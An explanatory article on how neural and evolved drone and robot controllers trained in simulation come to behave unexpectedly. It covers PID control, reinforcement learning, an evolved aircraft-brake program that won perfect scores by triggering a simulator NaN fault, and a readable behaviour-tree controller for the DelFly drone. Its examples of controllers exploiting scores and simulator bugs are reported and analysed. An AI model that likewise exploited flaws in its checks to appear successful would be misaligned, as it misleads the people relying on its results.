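# Neural and evolved drone controllers trained in simulation: how they come to behave in ways their designers did not intend

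## How a drone controller is programmed, trained or evolved

A drone controller is the part of a drone that turns sensor readings into commands for motors or control surfaces, many times a second. In most drones it consists of a few formulas that engineers wrote and tuned by hand. Since the 1990s researchers have also produced controllers by automatic search. They define a numerical score for performance, have a computer test many candidates in a simulator, and keep those that score well. The result may be a small neural network (a formula with many adjustable numbers) or a short program, and its only inputs and outputs are numbers.

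Some neural and evolved controllers fly very well, and some have also done things that nobody asked for, because the score or the simulator allowed it. Unintended behaviour here means behaviour that the training process selected or permitted and that the designers did not want or foresee. Understanding how it arises requires knowing what a controller computes and how a search finds one.

### The control loop

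A quadrotor, the common drone with four propellers, flips over or falls unless its controller constantly corrects its motion. Sensors measure the motion, and software called a state estimator uses the readings to work out the drone's position, speed and orientation. The controller compares these with the target and computes commands for the motors. The motors change the drone's motion, the sensors measure it again, and the loop repeats.

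Factory controllers work on the same principle. A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is an industrial computer that operates pumps, valves and conveyor belts by rules that a person wrote, such as "if the tank is full, close the valve". *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes its scan cycle. The PLC copies all its inputs into memory at once, so that they stay the same for the whole cycle. It then runs the program from top to bottom, copies the results to its outputs, does some housekeeping and starts again. A cycle typically takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds. The program thus acts as a function that the PLC applies in each cycle to the new inputs and to any timers and counters carried over from the previous cycle.

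Many control problems call for a graded response, and for these engineers mostly use a PID controller. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. With e as the error, meaning the target value minus the measured one, the command u is:

u = Kp × e + Ki × (accumulated sum of e) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

The three K's are constants, called gains, which an engineer sets. PLCs can run this formula too. The *PLC* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes PID control among their functions. Koch, Mancuso and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Reinforcement Learning for UAV Attitude Control* that nearly all commercial quadrotors used PID to control attitude, which way the vehicle points and leans.

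Take a drone that should hold a certain height. Let e be the height error in metres, v the climb speed in metres per second, and let the throttle run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 just enough to hover. A hand-written rule might be:

throttle = 0.5 + 0.3e − 0.1v

In this rule, 0.3e is the proportional term. The target is stationary, so the error shrinks exactly as fast as the drone climbs. This makes −0.1v the derivative term, which reduces the throttle as the drone rises. The rule has no integral term, so it can't fully correct for a weakening battery. If hovering now takes a throttle of 0.56, the drone settles 0.2 m below its target, where 0.3e supplies the extra 0.06 it needs. An integral term would keep growing while the error lasted, which would bring the drone up to its target.

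Real autopilots stack several such formulas. In PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, the position error sets a desired velocity, the velocity error sets a desired acceleration, and so on down through attitude and turning speed to the motors, with limits on the commands along the way, according to PX4's *Controller Diagrams*. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, repeats its attitude calculation 400 times a second on a common flight board, according to its *Copter Attitude Control*. Koch and colleagues found this kind of control close to ideal in stable conditions but possibly far from ideal with wind, a changing load or falling battery voltage. This weakness is a major reason to try other kinds of controller.

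### A neural network as a fixed formula

A neural network can take the place of the height rule. Researchers call the trained function from readings to commands a policy. Here is a very small one, with two inputs, two intermediate values (hidden units) and one output:

h1 = tanh(e − 0.8v)

h2 = tanh(−0.5e + 0.2v)

throttle = 0.5 + 0.4h1 − 0.1h2

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. It barely changes numbers near 0 and brings large positive or negative numbers close to 1 or −1, respectively. The constants, such as 0.8 and 0.4, are the network's weights.

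Suppose the drone is 1 m too low and climbing at 0.5 m/s. The first hidden unit computes 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and tanh turns this into about 0.54. The second computes −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4, which becomes about −0.38. The throttle is then 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.54 + 0.1 × 0.38, or about 0.75. The hand-written rule gives 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.05, which is also 0.75. Someone who tested only this situation would think the two controllers were the same.

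| Height error e | Climb speed v | Hand-written rule | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 1 m | 3 m/s | 0.50 | 0.14 |

At a climb of 3 m/s, the rule holds hover throttle and the network nearly shuts the motors down. Either might be sensible, since a drone rising that fast will soon overshoot. The rule is easier to predict, because every metre of error adds 0.3 to the throttle and every metre per second of climb subtracts 0.1, at any height and speed. The effect of an extra metre in the network depends on how fast the drone is already climbing, so a reader has to calculate it for each speed. The network's limits are still easy to see, because tanh has a fixed range that keeps the throttle between 0 and 1.

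A function with two inputs can be plotted in full on a sheet of paper. Networks that fly real drones have too many inputs for that, though they are small by the standards of present-day machine learning. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025) flew a 1.2 kg quadrotor with a network of 15 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and 4 outputs, one per motor. The network has a little over 3,000 weights. One pass through it takes about 93 microseconds on the flight board's processor, and the board runs it 650 times a second. PX4's *Neural Networks* page lists the same format of inputs for the autopilot's example network: three numbers for the position error, six for the drone's orientation, three for its velocity and three for its turning speeds. The network replaces all the formulas that would otherwise turn position into motor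 commands.

### Try, score, adjust

A network with 3,000 weights has too many for an engineer to set by hand. In machine learning, the weights are usually set by fitting the network to examples of correct answers, but designers have no such examples for motor commands. *Designing a Robust Low-Level Agnostic Controller for a Quadrotor* (Eduardo and Caarls, 2022) points out that only someone who already had a good controller could supply them. Designers can still score how well a flight went once it is over, and reinforcement learning and genetic algorithms both need only that score.

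In reinforcement learning the number is called the reward. Koch and colleagues trained networks to bring a simulated quadrotor to a commanded turning speed. They fixed the drone's centre of mass to a ball joint, so that it could rotate freely but not travel. Every simulated millisecond, a network with no memory of earlier steps received seven numbers (the errors in turning speed about three axes and the speeds of the four rotors) and returned four motor signals. The simulator then advanced by one step and returned a reward, calculated as minus the sum of the three errors, ignoring their signs, divided by the largest sum the designers allowed for. Errors of 1, 0.5 and 0 radians per second gave a reward of about −0.1, and a perfect match gave 0. The formula has no term for noise, heat or wear in the motors.

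Early in training, the network's commands are close to random. In rough terms, the algorithm compares the rewards that followed different commands in similar situations, counting later rewards as well as the immediate one, and shifts all the weights slightly to make the better commands more likely. Koch and colleagues repeated this over ten million steps, about 2.7 hours of simulated flight. Of the three algorithms they tried, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) did best, and the networks it trained outperformed a tuned PID controller in the simulator. Hegre and colleagues also used PPO.

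Koch and colleagues also tried a simpler reward of 0 when the error was below a threshold and −1 otherwise. This reward was closer to what a designer wants, but it worked poorly. Random early commands hardly ever brought the error below the threshold, so the algorithm had almost no successes to compare with failures. Designers therefore choose a score partly for how easily a search can improve it, which is one way the score begins to differ from what they want.

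A genetic algorithm borrows from animal breeding. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, describes its ingredients as copying, random variation and selection by a score, which this field calls fitness. For the toy network, a candidate is a list of seven numbers, such as 1, −0.8, −0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and −0.1. The algorithm might start with a hundred random lists, test each on the same simulated climb, and score it by its average height error. It keeps the ten best, makes altered copies of them until there are a hundred again, and repeats. It never analyses why a list did well. Genetic programming applies the same procedure to whole programs, where an alteration may swap one instruction for another.

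Both methods need a great many trials, and most of the early candidates would crash, which is the main reason for using a simulator. Speed is often another reason, since simulated physics can run much faster than real time. Koch and colleagues saved no time, however, because 2.7 hours of simulated flight took about nine hours of computing with PPO and 33 with the slowest algorithm. But in simulation they could reset the drone thousands of times without damaging it, and mount it on a frictionless joint that would be impractical to build.

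### From the simulator to the air

No simulator matches the real vehicle exactly. The difference between a controller's performance in simulation and on the real vehicle is called the reality gap. For their simulator, Hegre and colleagues weighed the drone, estimated its inertia from a computer model and calculated the motors' thrust from their speed in hover. They had only estimates of how long a motor takes to change speed, and used the same figure for speeding up and slowing down. In flight, the drone followed its square path much as it had in simulation, but the motor commands differed more. The researchers suspected that the estimated motor times were the cause.

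A common remedy is domain randomisation, varying the simulator's physical parameters during training so that the controller cannot depend on exact values. Eduardo and Caarls varied properties such as the drone's mass and propeller size, then tested the controller on a simulated course where the drone's weight changes suddenly as it picks up and drops a load. The controller did better than a PID controller whose gains they had optimised over the same range of drones. It also coped with a wider range of drones than a network trained without the variation. These results come from simulation, and the method covers only what somebody thought to vary. Their equations treat the motors' response time as negligible, for example, and varying mass or propeller size does not change that, although they did add delayed motor commands and sensor noise to the test course.

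Designers normally freeze the weights once training ends. Hegre and colleagues convert theirs into a fixed table of numbers, compile it into the autopilot and load it onto the flight board. Changing the weights in that module requires training a new network and rebuilding the software. The reward formula is not loaded onto the drone, so nothing computes a score in flight or adjusts the controller to raise it. The target position is an external input, so the controller doesn't change its own target either.

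In a 2024 briefing, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" systems, whose algorithms are fixed, from "learning" systems, which can keep changing in operation. Some experimental flight controllers are learning systems. Koch and colleagues cite one, tested in simulation, that adjusts its model of the drone's dynamics while following a given path.

A controller with frozen weights can still adapt in some ways. PX4's *Neural Network Control* page describes a second experimental module, RAPTOR, whose ready-trained policy adapts to different quadrotors without further training. A fixed function can do this if it carries some numbers over from one step to the next, as the integral term of a PID controller does when it compensates for a weak battery. In that case, training also produced the policy's response to the new drone.

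### Three origins of unintended behaviour

If the controller is a fixed function during flight, any odd behavior was already determined when training stopped. The possible causes are the score, the simulator, and the range of situations that training covered.

The score can reward behaviour the designer did not want. In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten seconds. Sims hoped they would walk or crawl, but the search produced tall, stiff bodies that fell over, because falling is fast. Lehman and colleagues retell this case and describe a later one in which changing the score did not fix the problem. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced towers that did not move. Krcah then scored the height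 reached by the block that had started lowest, and the search produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air.

Researchers disagree about how hard it is to write a good score. Eduardo and Caarls expected it to be trivial for a quadrotor, since the score would reward hovering and penalise loss of stability. Koch and colleagues warned that without careful design the trained policy may not reflect what its designers meant. Lehman and colleagues collected anecdotes that support this warning, and they think a badly specified score is probably the most common source of surprise in their field. But they chose the anecdotes from 90 submissions for being striking, so the collection can't show how often training goes wrong.

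The simulator can be wrong, or leave something out. When Sims evolved swimmers, the simulator calculated motion with a crude method that made larger errors when movements were fast. Creatures that twitched small body parts very quickly gained speed from those errors. The fault lay in the simulator rather than in scoring swimmers by their speed. Perhaps more often, there is no such error to exploit and the simulator merely lacks some property of the real machine, as with the motor times in the work of Hegre and colleagues.

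If a behaviour would have scored as well in a perfect simulator, the fault is usually in the score, as it was with the falling creatures. The twitching swimmers would have scored worse, so the simulator was to blame. Sometimes both are at fault, for instance when the score ignores motor wear and the simulated motors never wear.

It may also be that the situation never occurred in training. Suppose the drone never climbed faster than 1 m/s in any of the trials used to train the toy network. Its throttle of 0.14 at 3 m/s is then a side effect of weights adjusted for other situations, and no trial rewarded or penalised it. That throttle may work well, but nothing in the training gives a reason to expect it to. Engineers who want to certify learned components for aircraft try to address this by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which the component must work as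 expected. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), this definition should also guide the choice of training data.

A surprise is not always a fault. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, so it depends on the experimenter as much as on the machine. A fault is a failure to do the job, and many faults are predictable. Any control engineer could have predicted that a drone following the height rule would sag by 0.2 m on a weak battery.

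Unexpected behaviour can also work better than a hand-designed solution. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the connections between two light sensors and two wheels on small physical robots that had to drive towards a lamp. In the well-known hand-designed solution, each sensor drives the opposite wheel, and the robot steers towards the light with slight turns to either side. Many of the evolved robots instead spun their way to the lamp in loops. Spinning was less affected by differences between individual robots and led to fewer robots getting stuck in corners, although it looked wasteful. It also worked at high motor speeds, where the hand-designed robot could not correct its course quickly enough.

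## An evolved aircraft brake that exploited a number overflow

Some military runways have a cable across them to stop landing aircraft. The aircraft's hook catches the cable, the cable pulls tape off two drums, and a computer sets the brake pressure on the drums. In 1997 Robert Feldt, a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, used genetic programming to produce software for that computer. The search quickly returned programs with nearly perfect scores. The scores came from a fault in the simulator, and the programs would not have worked on a real runway.

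Feldt's original aim was to produce diverse versions of a program. Some safety-critical systems run several versions and let them vote, so that the others can outvote one that goes wrong. This helps only if the versions go wrong on different inputs, but programmers with similar training tend to make similar mistakes, and several teams cost several times as much as one. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) proposed evolving the versions automatically instead. The program's requirements came from a US Air Force specification, though Feldt added a note to the paper opposing any use of its ideas for aggressive military purposes.

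### What the brake had to do

The programs had to stop aircraft of 4,000 to 25,000 kg arriving at 30 to 100 m/s, with at most 8.81 × 10⁷ joules of kinetic energy. A program set the brake pressure for each successive 10 m of cable, about thirty times per landing. Its inputs described how far and how fast the cable had unwound. Depending on the run, they also included averages, such as the mean deceleration so far, or raw values, such as the time since braking began. They did not include the aircraft's mass, which a program could estimate only from how quickly the aircraft slowed down.

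*Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* (Feldt, 1998) gives the target stopping distance as 275 m. The tape allowed 335 m at most. The force in the cable or tape could not exceed 360 kilonewtons (kN), and to protect the pilot, the deceleration could not exceed 2.8 g (2.8 times the acceleration of gravity). The specification also limited the force on the aircraft's hook, but gave that limit only for certain combinations of mass and speed.

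Physics sets a minimum for the braking force. The mean force multiplied by the stopping distance must equal the aircraft's kinetic energy, ½mv², apart from small effects of air drag and rolling friction. For the most energetic landing, 8.81 × 10⁷ J divided by 335 m gives about 263 kN, roughly the weight of 27 tonnes. Stopping at the target distance takes about 320 kN.

| Aircraft | Kinetic energy | Mean force to stop in 335 m | Mean deceleration |
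|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 kg at 30 m/s | 0.18 × 10⁷ J | 5 kN | 0.14 g |
| 4,000 kg at 100 m/s | 2.0 × 10⁷ J | 60 kN | 1.5 g |
| 25,000 kg at 84 m/s | 8.81 × 10⁷ J | 263 kN | 1.1 g |

No single brake setting suits all of these aircraft. The heaviest needs 263 kN of braking force, which would slow the lightest at 6.7 g, far above the limit for the pilot.

### How the programs earned their scores

The score was a sum of penalties, so a perfect program scored zero. If the aircraft ran past 335 m, the program received 80% of the maximum penalty for that requirement, plus up to 20% more in proportion to the aircraft's speed at that point. The speed-based part let the search distinguish programs that had nearly stopped the aircraft from those that had hardly braked. In half of the parameter settings for the published runs, an aircraft that stopped in time could still add up to 30 points to the score,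 depending on its distance from the target. Stopping at 305 m, halfway between the target and the end of the tape, would add 15. The other three requirements had similar penalties.

Each program was a tree of arithmetic operations. An expression such as (drum speed × 3) + cable length has five nodes, and Feldt's first 80 published programs averaged about 100 nodes. In each run, the algorithm evolved a population of 1,000 programs over 200 generations. It chose each parent by drawing five programs at random and taking the best, then made new programs by swapping branches between parents and altering some at random. It tested each program on 25 simulated landings, for a total of about five million landings per run.

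### A perfect score without braking

Lehman and colleagues, including Feldt, described the episode two decades later. Feldt had expected the first good programs to take many generations, but they appeared almost immediately. When no bug turned up in the evolutionary algorithm, he suspected the simulator. In their account, the programs produced a force too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero, as a car's odometer does after its highest reading. The simulator then calculated no strain on the cable, the hook or the pilot, so the programs got perfect scores.

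In reality, a force of zero would leave the heaviest aircraft moving at 84 m/s, and it would pass the end of the tape after four seconds. A force of zero therefore explains a perfect result on only three of the four requirements, because an aircraft that nothing slows down should incur the penalty for running past 335 m.

An earlier description fits better. In *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (2002), Feldt wrote that the programs returned "not a number" (NaN) at a particular point in the simulation. Computers use NaN for the result of an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero. The simulator did not handle it correctly, and recorded a successful stop that had used no energy. A likely reason is that any test of whether NaN is greater than another number comes out false. If the simulator checked whether the stopping distance was greater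 than 335 m, or the deceleration greater than 2.8 g, both checks would come out false and it would add no penalty.

The two accounts may describe different steps of the same event. Feldt's simulator was written in Java, where a decimal number that grows too large becomes "infinity" instead of rolling over to zero. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN, so an overflow could have led to the NaN. However, the 2002 account was written closer to the events and fits Java's behavior better. The later account also places the brake on an aircraft carrier, whereas Feldt's papers describe a runway system.

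The fault was in the simulator rather than the score, since the same penalties in a correct simulator would have ranked these programs among the worst. A program that returned NaN at the right moment beat every program that actually braked, so it became a parent more often, and soon the whole population used the exploit. Feldt easily found the fault by tracing one simulated landing, then corrected it, reviewed the simulator for similar faults and restarted the experiment.

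Feldt caught this exploit because the scores were too good to believe. A fault that improved the scores by 2% would probably have raised no suspicion. Correcting one fault can leave others in place. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms that put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their model to forbid this, and the next results broke a different physical law.

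Voting among the versions would not have helped either, because they all come from the same simulator and can all inherit the same fault. Feldt called the simulator and its scoring a single point of failure that had to be free from errors.

### Where the later programs failed

The task was hard once the simulator was corrected. Feldt first evolved 80 programs, five at each of 16 parameter settings, and tested each on 10,000 landings that combined 100 masses with 100 speeds. On average, a program broke at least one limit in 1,299 landings, with a range from 392 for the best program to 3,609 for the worst. Larger programs did no better than small ones.

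Voting brought only modest gains. Feldt formed all 120 possible groups of three from the ten best programs and took a majority vote on whether each landing had succeeded. In 41 groups, the vote failed less often than the group's best member. The largest gain reduced failures from 559 to 444. The best programs tended to fail on the same landings, the problem Feldt had hoped to avoid.

In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999), Feldt used this weakness as a source of information. Feldt took 25 programs from each setting, 400 in all, and plotted the share that failed at each combination of mass and speed. The failures fell mainly in three areas of the plot.

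Light, fast aircraft slowed down too sharply, though often only slightly above the 2.8 g limit. Feldt attributed this to the programs not properly estimating the aircraft's mass. A program that brakes hard at once, in case the aircraft is heavy, will exceed the limit if the aircraft turns out to be light.

With heavy, fast aircraft, by contrast, some programs braked too gently at the start and had too little tape left to stop the aircraft, while others put too much force on the hook. Some programs did better on deceleration and worse on stopping in time, and others did the reverse, which Feldt took as a sign that the two requirements conflict.

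The third group of failures, in which the programs exceeded the hook-force limit, formed evenly spaced clusters in the middle of the plot. Each cluster lay just below one of the masses and speeds for which the specification gave a limit. This pattern would be expected if each limit also applied to somewhat lighter and slower aircraft, because those nearest the specified point would have the most energy to lose under the same limit. Just past that point, another limit applies and the failures thin out. The clusters therefore came from how the requirement was written, since nothing about a real aircraft changes abruptly at those masses and speeds.

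### Using evolution to find faults

Feldt suggested taking such findings to the customer before anyone wrote the final software. The customer could say whether it wanted hook-force limits at isolated points or a formula covering every mass and speed, and whether light aircraft would ever arrive that fast. If stopping heavy aircraft mattered more, a slightly higher deceleration limit might make the problem easier. None of the programs exceeded the 360 kN cable limit, so a weaker and cheaper cable might be enough.

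The suggestion about the cable shows how much such conclusions depend on the simulator. Feldt's simulator left out the oscillation caused by the tape stretching and the delay in the hydraulic brakes. Oscillation could raise the peak force in a real cable, so an engineer would have to check its effect before choosing a weaker cable. Feldt raised a different doubt, that the plot might show what is hard for evolved programs without memory rather than for a human programmer. A program that could store earlier readings might estimate the aircraft's mass better and fail in different cases.

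By 2002 Feldt had largely given up on using the evolved programs themselves. In the doctoral thesis *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), Feldt concluded that the braking task had been too hard for the algorithm. The programs used the programming language in unfamiliar ways and were difficult to understand. Other researchers later evolved a more readable kind of program, the behaviour tree, for a flapping-wing drone. Feldt admitted that people routinely trust systems they don't understand, but pointed out that somebody usually understands them. Feldt rejected evolved software for dependable systems unless there were strict limits on which parts of the system it could affect.

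Feldt saw more promise in using evolution to test software written by people. The brake programs had exposed a fault in the simulator by accident, and Feldt built a prototype tool to find faults deliberately. The tool searches for test cases that bring out new behaviour in a program and presents them to the developer, who must judge whether the behaviour is correct, just as a person had to recognise that a perfect landing with no braking was an error. In a case study on small problems, the tool found faults in both programs and their specifications.

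### Free energy in moving bodies

The brake exploit depended on one exceptional value. A simulator can also go wrong while every number in it looks ordinary, as it did with Sims's twitching swimmers. That simulator used Euler's method, which calculates the next position and speed as if the present speed and forces stayed constant throughout a time step. A weight on a spring shows what goes wrong. At each step, Euler's method multiplies the weight's energy by

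1 + (ωh)²

where h is the length of the step in seconds and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. Suppose h is 0.01. A weight that takes 6.3 seconds per swing (ω = 1) gains about 10% in energy over ten seconds. A weight that swings ten times as fast gains 1% at every step and ends with about 21,000 times the energy it started with. A real weight would gain none.

Lehman and colleagues describe two related cases. Sims's jumping creatures could knock two of their own corners together, which the collision code mishandled, throwing them into the air. In later work on soft robots by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The search produced bodies of only a few cells, which sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them out, giving them energy to vibrate across the floor. Cheney's team had to change the damping,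 the minimum body size and how the time step was calculated.

### Are these cases typical?

Lehman and colleagues picked striking anecdotes, so their evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that surprises are common. They suggest surveying researchers about how often they encounter surprises, which would provide some of the missing data on frequency.

Research papers, by contrast, tend to leave exploits out. Feldt's 1998 and 1999 papers on the brake omit the exploit and report the programs evolved after the correction. Feldt described the fault in 2002, when it supported an argument about testing, and quoted the researcher Peter Bentley's remark that such bugs "are never reported in any publication". A count of exploits based on the earlier papers would have missed this one.

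These biases matter less for the claim that a search can find and spread a fault the simulator's designers did not know about. One well-documented case is enough to support that claim, and Feldt's own account confirms the main facts of the brake story, even if the retelling changed the setting and perhaps the arithmetic. How often searches exploit such faults is much less certain. After correcting the simulator, Feldt bred the 400 programs and then 435 more, and the papers on them report no further exploit. But all 835 came from the same corrected simulator, so they are weak evidence of how many other simulators contain a fault that a search could find.

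## A flapping-wing drone with an evolved program that people could read

Feldt's evolved brake programs averaged about 100 nodes and were difficult to understand. In *Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics*, Scheper, Tijmons and colleagues (2014) at Delft University of Technology evolved a drone controller with only eight nodes, in a format that people could read and correct by hand. They flew it on the DelFly Explorer, a 20-gram drone with flapping wings. The drone had to search a square room for an open window and fly through it, using only its own cameras and processor. It crashed on its first real flights. The researchers worked out which parts of the program were responsible and changed a few numbers, after which the drone flew through the window in 14 of 26 flights.

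### How the behaviour tree worked

The DelFly carries two small cameras, 6 cm apart. Nearby objects shift more between the two images than distant ones do, and this shift is called disparity. Software on the drone reduced the images to four numbers:

- the horizontal position of the window in the image
- the window response, a measure of how certain the detection was, with lower values meaning more certain
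- the total disparity, which rises as the drone approaches a wall
- the difference in disparity between the left and right halves of the image, which indicates the nearer side

The controller had one output, a rudder setting from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). The real drone steers with ailerons, small flaps behind the wings, so in real flights the output set the ailerons instead. The throttle was fixed for a speed of about 0.5 m/s, and a person controlled the height in the real flights.

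A behaviour tree is a control program in the form of a tree of conditions and actions, which game developers use for computer-controlled characters. In the DelFly's trees, a condition compares one input with a threshold and either succeeds or fails. An action sets the rudder and always succeeds. Two other kinds of node run their branches in order. A sequence stops as soon as a branch fails, and a selector stops as soon as one succeeds. The drone runs the tree about ten times a second and applies the last rudder setting from each run.

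Scheper (2014), in *Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics*, a master's thesis with the same title as the paper, prints the evolved tree in full:

- Selector
  - Sequence
    - Set the rudder to 0.2 (slight right)
    - Is the total disparity below 132?
  - Sequence
    - Set the rudder to 1 (full right)
    - Is the window response below 69?
    - Set the rudder to −0.4 (moderate left)

If the walls are far away, the first sequence succeeds and the drone drifts slightly to the right. If a wall is near, the first sequence fails and the second one sets full right rudder. The tree then checks for a window. If it finds one, it replaces the right turn with a moderate left turn, and otherwise it keeps the right turn. The tree has no memory and uses only two of its four inputs. It doesn't use the window's position in the image, and it checks for a window only when a wall is near.

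### Evolving the tree

The search began with 100 random trees of about 5,000 nodes on average and ran for 150 generations. In each generation, every tree flew six times in a simulated room 8 m square with a window 0.8 m wide, for a total of about 90,000 flights. A tree that got through the window scored 1. Any other flight scored

1 / (1 + 3d)

where d is the distance in metres from the drone's final position to the centre of the window. A crash 3 m away scored 0.1, and a crash into the side of the frame, 0.4 m from the centre, scored about 0.45. The jump from 0.45 to 1 was there because, with distance alone, hitting the frame would have scored nearly as well as passing just inside it.

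This score ignores size, so the steady pressure towards small trees came from how the algorithm chose parents. Like Feldt's, it chose them from small random groups, but it passed over the best tree whenever the runner-up was smaller. The final winner had 32 nodes, and Scheper removed 24 that had no effect on the rudder, which left eight.

For comparison, the researchers wrote a tree of 22 nodes by hand. It made the drone steer to keep the window in the middle of the image, fly straight when the walls were far away, and turn away from the nearer side when they were close. The researchers had not foreseen that in a corner, this last rule would turn the drone from one wall towards the other and back until it crashed. They left the flaw in because they considered it typical of human design. The evolved tree always turned the drone right to avoid walls, so the drone did not get trapped in this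 way.

Scheper and colleagues tested both trees from the same 250 random starting positions in the simulator:

| | Hand-written tree | Evolved tree |
|---|---|---|
| Flights through the window | 82% | 88% |
| Mean flight time | 32 s | 40 s |
| Mean approach angle (0° is straight on) | 21° | 34° |
| Mean distance from window centre | 0.08 m | 0.15 m |

The evolved tree succeeded slightly more often but did worse on everything else. It circled the room more, approached the window from the left, and passed closer to the frame. The designers would have preferred a quick, straight flight through the middle, but the score did not reward one.

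### From the simulator to a real room

The simulator used a rough model of an earlier DelFly, based on its designers' intuition, and the real drone behaved quite differently.

| | Simulator | Real flight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Smallest turn radius | 1.25 m | 0.5 m |
| Response time of rudder or ailerons | 2.2 s | under 1 s |
| Decisions per second | 10 | 12 |
| Left and right turns | equal | unequal |
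| Air | still | drafts near the window |
| Room | 8 × 8 m | 5 × 5 m |

Turning speed is flight speed divided by turn radius, so at full rudder the real drone turned at 1 radian per second instead of 0.4. Turning also reduced its thrust somewhat, so a person had to keep correcting its height. According to Scheper's thesis, the success rate with the trees unchanged was "almost nil".

The researchers first tried to correct only the final approach to the window. This didn't work, because the approach depended on how the drone had come out of its previous turn away from a wall. They then went through the tree one behaviour at a time, comparing each with what it had done in the simulator.

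They began with the window check. In the real room the window response never fell below 69, so the condition always failed and the drone never made the left turn towards the window. They raised the threshold enough for the window to trigger the turn, but not so far that other parts of the room were likely to trigger it too.

In the simulator, the drone had begun its hard right turn about 4 m from the wall, halfway across the room. The halfway point in the smaller real room was 2.5 m from the wall, so they next changed the disparity threshold to make the drone turn there. Finally, they scaled down the turn command so that the real drone flew the wider turns of the simulated one.

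The repair took about three flights of three minutes each. In Robohub's *Evolutionary Approaches for Flying Robots with Guido De Croon* (2016), a podcast interview, de Croon said it was easy because the team could see which part of the tree was active at any moment. The hand-written tree took about eight flights to adjust, but according to Scheper's thesis, the team adjusted it first and carried its wall settings over to the smaller, evolved tree. The difference in flights therefore doesn't prove that the evolved tree was easier to repair.

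### The flight results

After the repairs, each tree flew 26 times. The evolved tree got through the window 14 times (54%) and the hand-written tree 12 times (46%). Chance could easily produce a difference of two flights. The 95% confidence interval for the evolved tree's success rate runs from about 35% to 71%.

Howard (2017) misreported these figures in *On Self-Adaptive Mutation Restarts for Evolutionary Robotics with Real Rotorcraft*, writing that the evolved tree's success rate fell from 88% to 46% in reality and that manual changes raised it to 54%. The 46% is the hand-written tree's success rate after its own adjustment. The error makes the reality gap look smaller than it was and the manual changes to the evolved tree look less effective.

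All 12 failures of the evolved tree were collisions with the edge of the window. De Croon blamed the drafts, saying the evolved drone had exploited the lack of wind in the simulator by flying close to the frame. The real flights are only weak evidence for this, because the hand-written tree hit the window's edge nearly as often, in 10 of its 26 flights. Its other four failures were crashes into walls. In successful flights, both trees passed an average of 0.12 m from the window's centre.

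Scheper's simulations are better evidence, because they changed one thing at a time:

| Simulated test | Hand-written tree | Evolved tree |
|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 82% | 88% |
| Random drafts of up to 0.14 m/s | 76% | 68% |
| Twice as many decisions per second | 87% | 75% |
| Room of 8 × 16 m | 8% | 31% |

Drafts lowered the evolved tree's success rate by 20 percentage points and the hand-written tree's by only 6, as de Croon's explanation predicts. But "exploited" is a strong word for what the evolved tree did. Feldt's programs gained their scores from an error in the simulator, whereas this simulator only left out the wind, and nothing in the simulator or the score favored keeping a safe distance from the frame.

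The decision rate may also have contributed. Scheper's thesis gives the simulator's rate as 5 decisions per second, but the paper gives 10. If the thesis is right, the real drone made decisions more than twice as often as the simulated one. Doubling the rate was enough to lower the evolved tree's score by 13 points.

Both trees did poorly in the long room, and the hand-written one did worse than the evolved one. Its author had also designed for a square room, without writing that assumption down. Hand-written controllers, like evolved ones, can therefore depend on the conditions they were designed for.

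Scheper combined the two approaches by keeping the structure of the hand-written tree and evolving its numbers. This version had the highest score in the simulator, 94%. The search changed the default from flying straight to turning hard right, and set one threshold so high that the rule for holding a turn close to a wall never applied. Scheper reports no real flights with this version.

### Would a neural network have needed retraining?

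Scheper and colleagues chose a tree because they thought a neural network would be hard to adjust by hand. A person can make the drone turn 2.5 m from the wall instead of 4 m by changing one number in the tree. In a network, that distance usually depends on many weights, and changing any of them also alters the commands in other situations. The researchers therefore expected a network to need retraining for the real drone, which can take a long time and risks more crashes.

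The researchers did not test this, since they flew no network on the window task. Some of the repairs would probably have worked on a network too. A network that received the same numbers would also have made the drone turn too tightly, and the researchers could have scaled down its output in the same way. They could also have shifted the window and disparity readings before feeding them to the network, with much the same effect as moving the two thresholds. Finding out which readings to shift would have been harder. With the tree, they only had to compare the window readings in the real room with the number 69.

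De Croon thinks neural networks can be understood. In the Robohub interview, he described evolving networks to find the source of an odour, then holding individual neurons at fixed values to see how the robot's actions changed. To check his explanation, he rewrote the strategy as a finite-state machine, a program that switches between a few named modes, and it performed about as well as the network. Because this took considerable effort, he decided to evolve something readable from the start.

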